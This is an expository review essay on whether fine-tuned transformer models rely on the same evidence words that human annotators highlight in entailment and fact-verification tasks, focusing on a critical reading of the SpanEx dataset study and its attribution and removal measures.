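# Whether fine-tuned transformer models share human inductive biases about which words count as evidence

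## What is compared when a model's evidence is set against a person's?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language software. Researchers first train it on large amounts of general text and can then fine-tune it, or train it further, for a particular job, such as deciding whether a passage supports a claim. The fine-tuned network returns only a label, while a person doing the same job can also point to the words that led to their answer. Researchers have collected many such words and use them to check whether the network depends on the same ones.

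*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) introduced SpanEx, a dataset of phrases that people marked as evidence, and reported signs of "an inductive bias similar to that observed in humans" in the models tested. Whether a comparison of words can support such a broad conclusion depends on what is being compared.

### The two tasks, and fine-tuning

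Most of the comparisons use one of two tasks. In the entailment task (natural language inference, or NLI), the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). For example, Ray Choudhury and colleagues pair the premise "Two women are running" with the hypothesis "Two men are walking", which is labelled a contradiction. The standard dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers saw an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, as *NILE* (2020) describes.

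In fact verification the input is a claim and an evidence text, and the model must decide whether the text supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. The standard dataset here is FEVER, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built from 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and then often altered. One of their examples is the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. The Wikipedia sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes it. (In the original task a system has to find that sentence in Wikipedia by itself. Studies of highlights, the words or phrases that people mark as reasons for a label, skip the search and supply the text.)

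To fine-tune BERT, a small transformer common in this literature, researchers join the two texts into one sequence and add an output layer that converts the network's final vector for the sequence into a probability for each label. For each training pair, they measure how far the correct label's probability falls below 1, then adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the gap. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) fine-tuned BERT to F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 88.43 out of 100 on SNLI and 89.49 on FEVER.

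Larger language models give the label as a word generated in reply to a prompt. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, fine-tuned three such models of seven or eight billion parameters for ten epochs on 5,000 examples of each task. Before fine-tuning, the models were 31 to 38 percent accurate on entailment, where guessing among the three labels is right a third of the time.

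In this kind of fine-tuning, the label is the only training signal, and the model gets no information about which words people marked. If the model then depends on those words, the match comes from the labels, the earlier training on general text, or the network's architecture.

### Inductive bias and the rule a model ends up with

An inductive bias leads a learner to prefer one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. SNLI is a useful example because single words in its hypotheses can predict the label. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier finding that "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and that a model given only the hypothesis still reaches 67 percent accuracy.

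Suppose a small training set has "sleeping" in the hypothesis of every contradiction and of no other pair. A learner could identify the contradictions by comparing the two sentences or by looking for "sleeping". Both rules fit the data perfectly, so the learner's inductive bias determines which one it adopts. If the training set also had a thousand entailed hypotheses containing "sleeping", the shortcut would no longer fit, and any competent learner would drop it, whatever its bias.

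The rule a trained model follows therefore depends on both its bias and its training data. Learners with different biases can learn the same rule if the data rule out the alternatives, and learners with the same bias can learn different rules from different data. Comparisons with human highlights examine a trained model on individual inputs, so at best they give evidence about the rule.

The literature does not always distinguish agreement about evidence from a shared inductive bias. Sun and colleagues describe agreement with human annotations as a test of "whether explanations exhibit an inductive bias akin to human reasoning". On the definition above, inductive bias is a property of a learner, not of an explanation. Agreement can show that a trained model and a group of annotators depend on the same words, but concluding that they share a bias takes a further argument.

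### Attribution scores

We can compare a model's evidence with a person's only if we know which words the model used. An attribution score estimates how much an input word contributed to the model's output. The obvious way to calculate one is to delete the word and record how far the model's probability for that output falls.

That method can miss every word that matters. In the example of the two women running and the two men walking, suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 whenever the input contains at least one complete clash (women against men, or running against walking) and 0.3 otherwise. Deleting "women" leaves the clash between running and walking, so the probability stays at 0.9 and "women" scores zero. For the same reason, "men", "running" and "walking" also score zero, the same as the irrelevant words "two" and "are".

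Shapley values repair this. The method adds a word to every possible subset of the other words and takes a weighted average of the change in output:

score(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i, and f(S) is the model's output when given only the words in S. In the imaginary model, each of the four clashing words now scores 0.15 and the others score zero, so the scores add up to the full rise from 0.3 to 0.9. Exact scores take a lot of computation. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) counts an average of 27.4 words per entailment item, and 27 words have more than 130 million subsets, so researchers estimate the scores from a sample of subsets.

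Gradient methods require much less computation. A network represents each word as a vector, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if that vector changed a little. The size of the gradient is the word's score, which many papers call saliency. Input-times-gradient multiplies the gradient by the vector itself, so the score reflects what the word contributes as well as how sensitive the output is to it.

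Both measure only the effect of small changes to the actual input, and they can miss a word for the same reason that deletion does. Once one clash has pushed the output up, small changes to the other hardly move it. Integrated gradients address this by starting from a blank input, moving to the real one in small steps and adding up the gradients along the way. The total includes influence that has levelled off by the time the whole sentence is in place.

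At each layer, a transformer rebuilds every word's vector as a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the sequence, and these attention weights can serve as scores. Sun and colleagues use the weights between each word and the first position in the sequence, from a single set of weights in the last layer. But by the last layer each vector already carries information from its neighbours, so a large weight on the position of "women" need not mean that "women" mattered. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suggest that this mixing is probably why attention weights often fail as explanations.

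So "the words a model relies on" is always shorthand for the words that one particular method picks out.

### Overlap and removal

Researchers compare models with people in two directions. An overlap comparison starts from the model, ranking the input words by attribution score, keeping the top few and counting how many of them people highlighted. Fayyaz and colleagues give the premise "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and the hypothesis "There are ten children playing", where the highlights are "five" and "ten". They keep as many top-ranked words as the person marked, here two. If those were "ten" and "children", precision (the share of chosen words that were highlighted) and recall (the share of highlighted words that were chosen) would both be 0.5, and so would the F1 score. DeYoung and colleagues avoid fixing the number of words in advance by going down the whole ranking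 and summarising how precision changes as recall rises.

Annotators explain the correct label, but a model sometimes predicts a different one. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore compute the scores for the correct label even when the model gets the item wrong.

Overlap measures plausibility, or how well an explanation of a model matches what people regard as good reasons. It doesn't measure whether the attribution method correctly identified the words the model uses. If overlap is low, the model may use different words than people do, or the method may have misidentified the words it uses, and the overlap score can't distinguish between the two.

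A removal comparison starts from the person. It takes the highlighted words, deletes or masks them, runs the model again and records what happens to the output. The property at stake is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. DeYoung and colleagues measure it with two differences, where p is the probability of the label that the model predicted on the full input:

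comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the chosen words)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(chosen words alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the chosen words are removed, so a large value is good. Sufficiency is how much the output changes when only the chosen words are kept, so a small value is good. Papers calculate these scores differently, so readers need to check whether high or low is good. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) subtract the sufficiency difference from 1 so that high means good, and Sun and colleagues count changes of label instead of changes in probability.

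Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree for reasons that have little to do with whether the person found the right words. Suppose an annotator marks only "women" and "men" in the earlier example. The imaginary model still gives 0.9 when it sees only those two words, so sufficiency is perfect. It also gives 0.9 when they are removed, so comprehensiveness is zero, even though the model does use those words, because the remaining text contains a second reason for the same prediction.

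Conversely, the words people highlight can be necessary for a model's prediction but not sufficient for it. In one item from Carton and colleagues, the premise has a man who "sits" on a couch, the hypothesis has him "laying down" on it, and the highlights are "sits" and "laying". Comprehensiveness is 0.999, meaning the prediction collapses when those two words are removed. Sufficiency is 0.002 on their scale, where 1 is best, meaning the prediction also collapses when only those words are kept. They attribute this to the model not having learned the expected rule, that sitting and laying conflict. Another explanation may be that two bare verbs are unlike anything in its training data. Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge this concern about every test that deletes or masks words, and it remains unresolved.

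The annotators were explaining a label, not a model. Computing comprehensiveness for their highlights therefore tests whether the words that justify a label to a person also explain the model's behavior.

### What annotators had to mark in e-SNLI

Both comparisons use the human highlights as the reference, so it matters how people chose them. The main source for entailment is e-SNLI, for which Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 crowd workers to annotate SNLI. Each worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words essential to that label, and then wrote a one-sentence explanation that had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words. Each training pair has one annotation, and each validation and test pair has three.

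Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment, and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, the interface let them highlight words only in the hypothesis. Any reader must consider the premise to judge a pair neutral, but a model gets no credit for using premise words in these pairs because workers could not mark them.

The instructions also steered workers towards the less obvious parts of the pair and away from words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise. For example, if the premise is that a man "leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is that he is touching a truck, the inference needs the same man and the same truck on both sides, but the instructions direct workers to highlight the more interesting step from leaning to touching. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*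 (2025) notes that leaving out the shared words makes some of the annotations unconvincing. Leaving them out also biases the overlap comparison against any model that matches repeated words, even where matching is part of the correct reasoning.

How much people highlighted also depends on the label. Carton and colleagues found that people highlighted about a quarter of the words overall, close to 40 percent for entailment and 16 percent for neutral. This share, the highlight density, determines how closely randomly chosen words will match people's highlights.

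The workers may not have marked every relevant word. Carton and colleagues expect that they did, because the texts are short and the instructions asked for all relevant words. But the original rules were less demanding. For neutral and contradictory pairs, Camburu and colleagues encouraged workers to give every reason but accepted explanations that gave only one. For entailment pairs, they wanted workers to justify every new part of the hypothesis. In a sample of 1,000, they judged 19.55 percent of the written explanations for entailment wrong, partly because workers often mentioned only one of the arguments needed. Workers built their explanations from the highlighted words, so the highlights probably have similar gaps. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), who review 65 explanation datasets in *Teach Me to Explain*, observe that instructions for highlighting typically encourage a short and sufficient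 selection and do not ask for a complete one.

The wording of instructions can by itself change which words people mark. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave crowd workers the same texts with different instructions. Workers told to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer marked the fewest words, and the fewest function words such as "the". Some attribution methods looked more or less plausible depending on which instructions the workers had followed. Chiang and Lee used film reviews and commonsense questions, so the size of the effect on entailment is unknown, but e-SNLI's instructions were more directive than most of theirs.

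### Sentences or words in FEVER

Thorne and colleagues had FEVER's original annotators read the opening sections of Wikipedia pages and mark the whole sentences needed to justify a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". Claims that Wikipedia could not settle have no evidence marked. When DeYoung and colleagues adapted FEVER for ERASER, they kept the marked sentences but dropped the unsettled claims, which left two labels, and the claims whose evidence lies in more than one document. Carton and colleagues use this version and list its highlights as sentence-level, with an average of 53.6 highlighted words per text and an average text length of 320.7 words.

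Researchers who want smaller units have to get them from another source. SpanEx provides phrases for a subset of FEVER, linked in pairs between claim and evidence. Sun and colleagues needed word-level annotations and found that FEVER had none, so they used the individual words in SpanEx's pairs as an approximation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same approximation.

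| Highlights | Unit that people marked | Labels covered |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues | Words, with limits that depend on the label | All three |
| FEVER, Thorne and colleagues | Whole sentences | Supported, refuted |
| FEVER in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues | Whole sentences | Supported, refuted |
| FEVER in SpanEx, Ray Choudhury and colleagues | Linked phrases | All three |
| FEVER in Sun and colleagues | Linked phrases, from which the researchers took single words | All three |

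It is less clear how much text people highlighted in the two-label FEVER data that Fayyaz and colleagues use. They describe the highlight only as a specific portion of the evidence, and the example they print is a fragment, "Alton, on, October, 15". But a random choice of as many words as the person marked has an expected F1 equal to the share of words marked, and for FEVER they report 33.9 percent. A third of an evidence text is much more than a few decisive words, so most of these highlights are probably sentences or something close to them.

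The unit matters because attribution methods score single words. In the sentence about Kauai, the word that refutes the claim is "Hawaiian". A model that depends almost entirely on that word is doing what a careful reader does, and it would score well against a word-level highlight. The sentence-level highlight contains six words, so a perfect overlap score would require even "is" and "the" to rank above every word in the rest of the evidence. An overlap score on sentence-level FEVER therefore mostly measures whether a model's important words fall in the right sentence.

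FEVER's evidence annotations are also incomplete. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators go over one percent of the data with no suggested time limit, looking for every sentence in Wikipedia that could count as evidence. Against that standard, 95.42 percent of the sentences that ordinary annotators chose were correct, but they had found only 72.36 percent of the evidence sentences. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, the expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) attributes the gaps to a trade-off between speed and coverage. In a removal comparison, such gaps lower comprehensiveness because the prediction may stay the same when the marked sentence is removed if an unmarked one states the same fact.

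### How far annotators agree with one another

If people disagree about which words are the evidence, no model can agree with all of them. Agreement between annotators is usually measured with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.743 for e-SNLI, over 9,807 items with three annotators each, and an F1 of 0.799.

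These figures overstate how much the annotators agree, because DeYoung and colleagues compared each person with the majority vote of the three, which includes that person's own vote. If three people each marked a quarter of the words at random, independently of one another, each would still agree with the majority at a kappa of about 0.43. Agreement of 0.743 is well above that, so people clearly share some view of what the evidence is, but the margin above chance is smaller than the figure suggests.

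For FEVER, the benchmark reports a kappa of 0.854, based on 24 documents that members of the research team annotated again and compared with the existing highlights. This kappa measures agreement on which sentences to mark, and there are far fewer ways to differ over sentences than over words. Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims and report a separate figure of 0.6841, which measures agreement on the verdict, not on which sentences to mark.

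On e-SNLI, a single human annotator scores an F1 of roughly 0.80 against the majority vote, helped by the fact that the annotator's own highlights count towards that vote. This score is a sensible practical ceiling for a model, but a model could in principle exceed it, because a majority vote smooths out the individual quirks that lower each person's score. Every e-SNLI training pair has highlights from only one person, so a model compared with those highlights is marked down for all of that person's quirks.

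## Why did the SpanEx study conclude that models share a human bias?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues give two reasons for claiming that models share a human bias. In their conclusion, they say that removing the phrases people marked changes a model's output more than removing random phrases does. In their introduction, they say that removal does more damage where more annotators marked the same phrases. They also rank the relations between phrases by how much each one matters to the models. That ranking is better evidence than the comparison with random phrases, but they don't mention it in their conclusion.

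### Pairs of phrases and the relations between them

SpanEx has 7,071 annotated items, 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER, with roughly equal numbers for each label. The study treats FEVER's evidence as a premise and its claim as a hypothesis. It also maps FEVER's verdicts onto the entailment labels, so that "refutes" counts as contradiction and "not enough info" as neutral.

Each SpanEx annotation is a span interaction, a pair of phrases, one from each text, with a named relation between them. Ray Choudhury and colleagues call SpanEx the first dataset of phrase pairs with labelled relations. This slightly overstates its novelty, because the annotators for *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (2021) had already picked out phrases from both sentences of SNLI pairs and tagged them with entailment labels. But SpanEx has finer relations and also covers fact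 verification.

The relations come from natural logic, a system MacCartney and Manning developed to work out entailment from relations between phrases, without translating whole sentences into formal logic. A hypernym is the more general of two terms, and a dangler is a phrase with no partner in the other text.

| Relation | Example, premise first | Label it is relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "two young children", "two kids" | Entailment |
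| Hypernym in the hypothesis | "French dinner", "dinner" | Entailment |
| Hypernym in the premise | "a couple", "married" | Neutral |
| Dangler in the hypothesis | no partner in the premise | Neutral |
| Antonym | "one tan girl", "a boy" | Contradiction |

Annotators marked spans at two levels. A high-level span is the longest meaningful phrase, short of the whole text, that has one of these relations to a phrase in the other text, and a low-level span is the shortest. In the pair about the women running and the men walking, "two women" and "two men" are high-level antonyms, and "women" and "men" are low-level ones. Low-level spans are usually one token (a word or punctuation mark) long, while high-level spans average about 2.5 to 6.5 tokens, depending on the relation and the dataset.

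Three professional annotators, all university-educated and fluent in English, marked every item. They first trained on 200 items from each dataset, with two feedback sessions. Like e-SNLI's workers, they saw the correct label, and the rules tied each label to particular relations. A contradiction had to contain at least one antonym pair, and items with other labels could contain none. A neutral item needed either a hypernym in the premise or a dangler in the hypothesis. In an entailment, every part of the hypothesis had to have a synonym or a more specific counterpart in the premise. The researchers sent items back for correction if they broke these rules.

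One example in the copy of SpanEx on Hugging Face is the claim that Natasha Lyonne was born in 1995. The evidence is a Wikipedia sentence, with its page title in front, that gives two versions of her name and her date of birth, April 4, 1979. At the high level, all three annotators linked the name in the claim to the page title and to both versions in the sentence, as synonyms. They also linked "was born in 1995" to "born April 4 , 1979" as antonyms. They then looked within that pair for smaller parts that still clashed, and all three linked "1995" to "1979".

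No annotator marked the part about being an actress, because nothing in the claim corresponds to it. The study uses software to add unmatched parts like this as "danglers". It also adds low-level synonyms where the same word appears in both texts, because annotators were told to skip exact matches.

### How often the three annotators chose the same pair

The three annotators usually disagreed on the exact boundaries of a pair. By the published counts, all three chose the same low-level pair in 11 percent of cases on SNLI and 15 percent on FEVER, and the same high-level pair in 24 and 33 percent. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore tried a looser rule, under which two pairs match if they share at least one token on each side. All three annotators then agreed in about two thirds of high-level cases on both datasets, but in only 20 percent of low-level cases on SNLI and 33 percent on FEVER.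 Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that annotators were giving complementary reasons at the low level. This is plausible, but it also means that "the human explanation" of an item is often three partly different explanations.

When all three annotators chose the same pair of spans, they mostly agreed on the relation, with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.92 under exact matching. Some of this agreement comes from the label, because an annotator who knows that an item is an entailment has only two relations to choose from. Kappa doesn't fully correct for this, because it estimates chance agreement across the whole dataset, where there are more relations.

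The pairs that all three annotators marked also don't always decide the label. Of the 4,730 such high-level pairs in FEVER, 4,412 are synonyms. Many of those on Hugging Face link a name in the claim, such as "Kareena Kapoor", to the same name in the evidence, and two readers will agree on that link whatever they think of the claim.

### What the test measures

Ray Choudhury and colleagues used the labels to fine-tune four versions of BERT (base and large, each with and without capital letters) and two sizes of RoBERTa, a closely related model. They trained three copies of each model for different numbers of epochs and kept the best one.

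The study's main measure is a form of comprehensiveness called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Normally a researcher removes the most important word from the input, then the two most important, and so on, recording after each step how far the probability of the model's original prediction has fallen. The area summarises these falls in one number. SpanEx's annotators did not rank their pairs, so the study had no order in which to remove them. In effect, it divided the comprehensiveness of the marked spans by the number of tokens removed, because removing more text usually makes the probability fall further.

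Suppose a model assigns "refutes" a probability of 0.95 for the claim about Natasha Lyonne, and 0.35 after "1995" and "1979" are removed. The probability falls by 0.60, and dividing that by the two removed tokens gives a score of 0.30.

The study compares these scores with two baselines. Random Phrase draws both phrases of a pair at random, one from each text. Part Phrase keeps one phrase that an annotator marked and draws the other at random, to check whether the model needs both phrases. The researchers sampled the number of pairs and the length of the phrases from the same distributions as in the annotations. They argue that if the models reason as the annotators do, the human pairs should score significantly higher than both baselines.

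The study also reports sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy, which is the model's accuracy when only the marked spans remain. It divides these by the number of tokens too.

### Results on SNLI and FEVER

At the low level, the relevant pairs scored higher than Random Phrase for all three labels on both datasets, which makes six cases out of six. They scored higher than Part Phrase in five, the exception being SNLI entailment. They also scored higher than the irrelevant relations in four of the six. (The paper's rank table, which requires only one of a label's relevant relations to come first, makes that five.)

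The SNLI scores are averages over the models and annotators:

| SNLI label and relevant relation | Low-level pairs | High-level pairs | Random Phrase | Part Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, antonym | 0.215 | 0.088 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| Neutral, hypernym in the premise | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| Entailment, hypernym in the hypothesis | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.076 |
| Entailment, synonym | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.076 |

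The win over chance in all six cases thus includes a synonym score of 0.043 against 0.042.

The results are much worse at the high level, where the relevant pairs beat both baselines only for SNLI contradiction and SNLI neutral. On FEVER, the baselines mostly scored higher than the relevant pairs, and Part Phrase scored highest for all three labels. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that the long FEVER phrases contain a lot of extraneous text.

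The study then combines the three measures. For each combination of dataset, label, level and measure, it finds the rank of the most important relevant relation. That relation ranks first in 64 percent of the 36 cases (23), in the upper half but not first in 31 percent (11), and in the lower half in 5 percent (2). If every ranking were random, a relevant relation would still come first about 30 percent of the time, because entailment and neutral each have two relevant relations. The models did about twice as well, but the 36 cases are far from independent because they share the same models and texts.

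The cased versions of BERT base and BERT large relied least on the relevant pairs for refuted and unsettled FEVER claims. Their F1 scores were 86.2 and 87.2 on the full test set, but only 68.9 and 46.8 on the annotated items. Of the other four models, three scored above 83 on those items and RoBERTa base scored 81.1. Ray Choudhury and colleagues took this as further support for a shared bias, because the models that did badly on the annotated items were the ones that relied least on the human evidence.

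The scoring method itself produces much of that link. It measures the change in the probability of the label the model predicted, but which relation is relevant depends on the correct label. If a model wrongly predicts "supports" for the claim about Natasha Lyonne, there is no reason for removing "1995" and "1979" to lower the probability of "supports". A model that gets half the items wrong will therefore almost automatically score low on relevant pairs. Sampling error also can't explain a fall from 87.2 to 46.8 on some three thousand items. The annotated items are a random subset of the test data, except that the researchers discarded the 16.8 percent of FEVER items with several evidence sentences. Something about how the items were prepared may have disrupted those two models' predictions, in which case the comparison reveals little about reasoning.

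Comparing AOPC scores between models is risky. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that the highest and lowest scores a model can reach depend on its inner mechanism, so the same score can be good for one model and poor for another. This affects the comparison of the six models and, to a lesser degree, the averages over them, but not a ranking of relations within a single model.

### The paper's own method for extracting phrase pairs

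The last experiment in the study tries to find phrase pairs without annotators. Each layer of a transformer has several sets of attention weights, called heads. The method takes the head in the top layer that contributes most to the classification and keeps only the weights that connect a token in one text to a token in the other. An existing algorithm, Louvain community detection, then groups tokens that have more connections with one another than expected by chance. The method joins neighbouring tokens in a group into phrases and ranks the resulting pairs by the attention between them.

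Some of the pairs are good. For the contradiction between a premise about "one tan girl" and a hypothesis about "a boy", the top pair links exactly those two phrases. But for another contradiction, the top pair links "feeling" with "is".

With the three top pairs, the method had significantly higher post-hoc accuracy than the baselines and slightly better sufficiency. But random phrases did much better on comprehensiveness than the method's own phrases. Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe this as modest success, which seems fair. The later framework of Sun and colleagues and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* nonetheless use the method as an example of how to generate explanations from phrase pairs.

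The failure on comprehensiveness is a small problem for the main argument. A model's attention should reflect its workings more closely than an annotator's opinion does, yet the pairs drawn from attention scored worse than random phrases. The study uses the same kind of measure to show that models depend on human pairs. Attention may be a poor guide here, or a high score may reflect something other than finding the right words.

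### Were the random phrases a fair match?

Dividing comprehensiveness by the number of tokens is supposed to make long and short phrases comparable, but it overcorrects. In the Natasha Lyonne example, removing the two years lowered the probability by 0.60, for a score of 0.30. The high-level phrases, "was born in 1995" and "born April 4 , 1979", contain the same two years plus seven tokens that add little. If removing these phrases also lowers the probability by 0.60, the score is 0.60 / 9, or about 0.07, which is less than a quarter of the score for the years alone.

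Length also limits the score. A probability can't fall by more than 1, so removing nine tokens can't score above 0.11 (1/9), however important they are. The low-level antonyms on SNLI average 0.215, which is above that limit.

This would not matter if the baselines for low-level pairs were also about one token long on each side, but the published scores suggest that they weren't. The table of scores has one row per label for each baseline and lists it under the high level. Likewise, for contradictions, the low-level ranking contains only six relations, while the high-level ranking contains the same six plus the two baselines. So the low-level pairs appear to have been compared with random phrases several tokens long, and some of their advantage comes from the effect of length on the score.

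The comparison is fairer at the high level, where the phrases were at least built to resemble the baselines in length. There the human pairs beat both baselines on comprehensiveness in two of six cases, but they do better on sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy. For all three SNLI labels, the relevant pairs beat both baselines on these two measures by wide margins. For contradictions, the sufficiency score is 0.008 for antonyms and 0.036 for Random Phrase, where lower is better. The models seem to get more from the human phrases than from random phrases of similar length on SNLI, but the evidence on FEVER is mixed.

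The content of the phrases matters as well as their length. The guidelines told annotators not to mark articles at the low level, but a random phrase can include "the" or "a", which rarely affect the label. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) removed classes of words from the inputs of a fine-tuned BERT model, using another entailment dataset. Removing nouns, verbs or adverbs hurt accuracy most, while removing conjunctions or numerals made little difference. An annotator who picked nouns and verbs without considering the label might therefore beat random phrases. SpanEx's baselines can't rule this out. A random noun or verb from each text would have been a better control for the low-level pairs.

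(Numerals show the limits of such averages. In the Natasha Lyonne item, the year is the entire case against the claim.)

Part Phrase can also make a model that ignores the premise look as if it compares the two texts. In the version that the study reports in its main results, the annotated phrase comes from the premise and the random phrase from the hypothesis. Suppose a model has learned to predict contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", whatever the premise says. Removing a human pair such as "running" and "sleeping" destroys the prediction. Removing "running" and a random phrase from the hypothesis usually leaves "sleeping" in place, so the prediction survives and the human pair appears more important. The reverse version, which removes the annotated hypothesis phrase and a random premise phrase, would expose this model. Ray Choudhury and colleagues ran it but put the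 charts in an appendix, remarking that the trends were similar. They should have made it the main version, because single words in SNLI hypotheses predict the label so well.

### Why entailment came out badly

The weak results for entailment may be due to a flaw in the test rather than in the models. For example, an annotator links "French dinner" in the premise "All workers joined for a French dinner" to "dinner" in the hypothesis "All workers joined for a dinner". Removing both phrases leaves "All workers joined for a" in each text. Because these fragments are identical, a model that compares the texts properly should still predict entailment, so the annotator's pair scores close to zero.

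Part Phrase removes "French dinner" from the premise and something else, perhaps "All workers", from the hypothesis. The hypothesis still mentions a dinner but the premise doesn't, so the premise no longer entails it. The same sensible model therefore changes its answer. On entailment items, Part Phrase should score higher than the human pairs if the model reasons well, and on SNLI it does, at both levels. Contradictions don't have this problem, because removing both halves of a clash removes the reason for the label.

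This doesn't explain why the highest low-level score for SNLI entailment, 0.074, belongs to danglers in the hypothesis, since removing an unmatched phrase from the hypothesis should make entailment easier to predict. Perhaps the remaining fragments are too strange for the model to classify sensibly.

The synonym category has another weakness as a test of agreement with people. The study merged the synonyms that annotators marked with exact matches that software added. Software supplied 84 percent of the low-level synonym pairs in entailment items on SNLI and 95 percent on FEVER. The entailment scores for synonyms therefore mostly concern repeated words that no annotator marked.

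### What the rules settled before annotation began

The SpanEx annotators already had the answer to each item and had to justify it in a vocabulary that the researchers had taken from natural logic. A contradiction without an antonym went back for correction. The annotations therefore don't show that people rely on antonyms to recognize contradictions, though Ray Choudhury and colleagues present them as a record of how people decide.

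The SpanEx data on Hugging Face includes an example that the annotation labels fit poorly. The claim that *The Office* was filmed in front of a live audience is contradicted by evidence that it was filmed "without a studio audience". All three annotators linked "without" to "in front" as low-level antonyms. These are not opposites in any ordinary sense, but the contradiction depends on them, and the annotators had all received the same training and followed the same rules.

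An antonym in SpanEx is roughly a pair of phrases that make the label "contradiction" correct. When the models depend on antonyms to predict contradictions, they are using words that are relevant in the sense that they make the label correct. It would be surprising if an accurate model didn't do this to some extent. The main alternative, and a serious one, is that the model uses a shortcut. But whether a model uses a shortcut or the relevant words is a different question from whether it shares a bias with people.

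The circularity affects only the human side of the comparison, because the models never saw the annotations or the rules.

### Whether high-agreement pairs are just easier

To test whether AOPC scores were linked to annotator agreement, Ray Choudhury and colleagues split the pairs in the relevant relations by whether one, two or all three annotators had chosen them. The scores rose with agreement. The researchers call this a strong correlation, without giving a coefficient, and say it indicates that models and people have the same inductive biases.

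Shorter spans could produce part of the pattern. Three annotators are more likely to agree on exact boundaries when there are fewer places to put them, and dividing by the number of tokens favours short spans. In the item about *Annie*, which the claim describes as a car, all three annotators linked "film" to "car", but only one linked the longer "Annie (2014 film)" to "car". Both pairs contain the same clash, but the longer one will score lower per token. Span length can explain only so much on SNLI, where low-level spans for the relevant relations differ little in length, averaging between 1.06 and 1.12 tokens. It could matter more on FEVER, where low-level antonyms average 1.42 tokens.

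Repetition in the text is a more troublesome explanation. The evidence for the claim that *The Maze Runner* is a sports competition contains the word "film" three times, counting the page title, and annotators had to choose which "film" to link to the claim. Two linked the word in "The film" to "competition", and one of those two also linked the other mentions. The third chose the word in "film series" and linked it to a longer phrase. All three noticed the same clash, but their annotations did not agree under exact matching.

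When the researchers remove one of these pairs, the model can still see what *The Maze Runner* is if another "film" remains in the evidence. With Natasha Lyonne, the evidence contains only one year of birth, so all three annotators chose it, and the model has no substitute once it's removed. A fact that appears once therefore produces higher agreement and a larger fall in probability than a fact that appears three times. This would produce the correlation even if the model and the annotators had nothing in common except the ability to read the evidence.

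Obviousness has a similar effect. A short program for comparing dates could find the clash between "1979" and "1995". People agree on such cases and models learn them easily. Both do worse on subtle cases, but this shared difficulty is weak evidence of a shared bias.

The gradient for neutral items is also based on very little data. The relevant pairs are those with the hypernym in the premise. All three annotators agreed on only 23 such low-level pairs in SNLI and 2 in FEVER, and an average over 2 pairs is not enough to support a trend.

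The study's existing data would have been enough to check most of this. Comparing high- and low-agreement pairs of equal length, in texts where the key word appears only once, would show whether any of the gradient remains.

### What the ranking by relation adds

Besides the above-chance result, the study found that the models depended on different relations for different labels, as natural logic predicts. This finding is the best reply to these objections because the comparison needs no random phrases, so it avoids most of the problems with them.

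For SNLI contradictions at the low level, removing antonyms gives a score of 0.215 and removing synonyms gives 0.009. Both kinds of span are about one token long, and neither contains many articles, because the annotators skipped those and the software discarded matches between function words. An item may contain several synonym pairs and only one antonym pair, which lowers the synonym score when the researchers divide by the number of tokens, but that could hardly produce a gap of more than twenty to one. A model that gave weight to nouns and verbs in general, regardless of how the two texts relate, shouldn't produce such a gap either.

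The two kinds of hypernym make a clearer comparison because they involve the same relation and differ only in direction. When the premise has "a couple" and the hypothesis has "married", the hypothesis adds something the premise doesn't guarantee, so the item is neutral. When the more general term is in the hypothesis, that pair gives no reason to doubt entailment. For neutral SNLI items, high-level hypernyms score 0.060 in the premise and 0.015 in the hypothesis. Their average lengths are similar, at 4.48 and 3.77 tokens, and the longer phrases should, if anything, score lower.

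The agreement gradient is also informative if it holds after controlling for length and repetition. It shows whether a model depends more on evidence that convinced three people than on evidence that convinced one, which a comparison with random phrases can't show.

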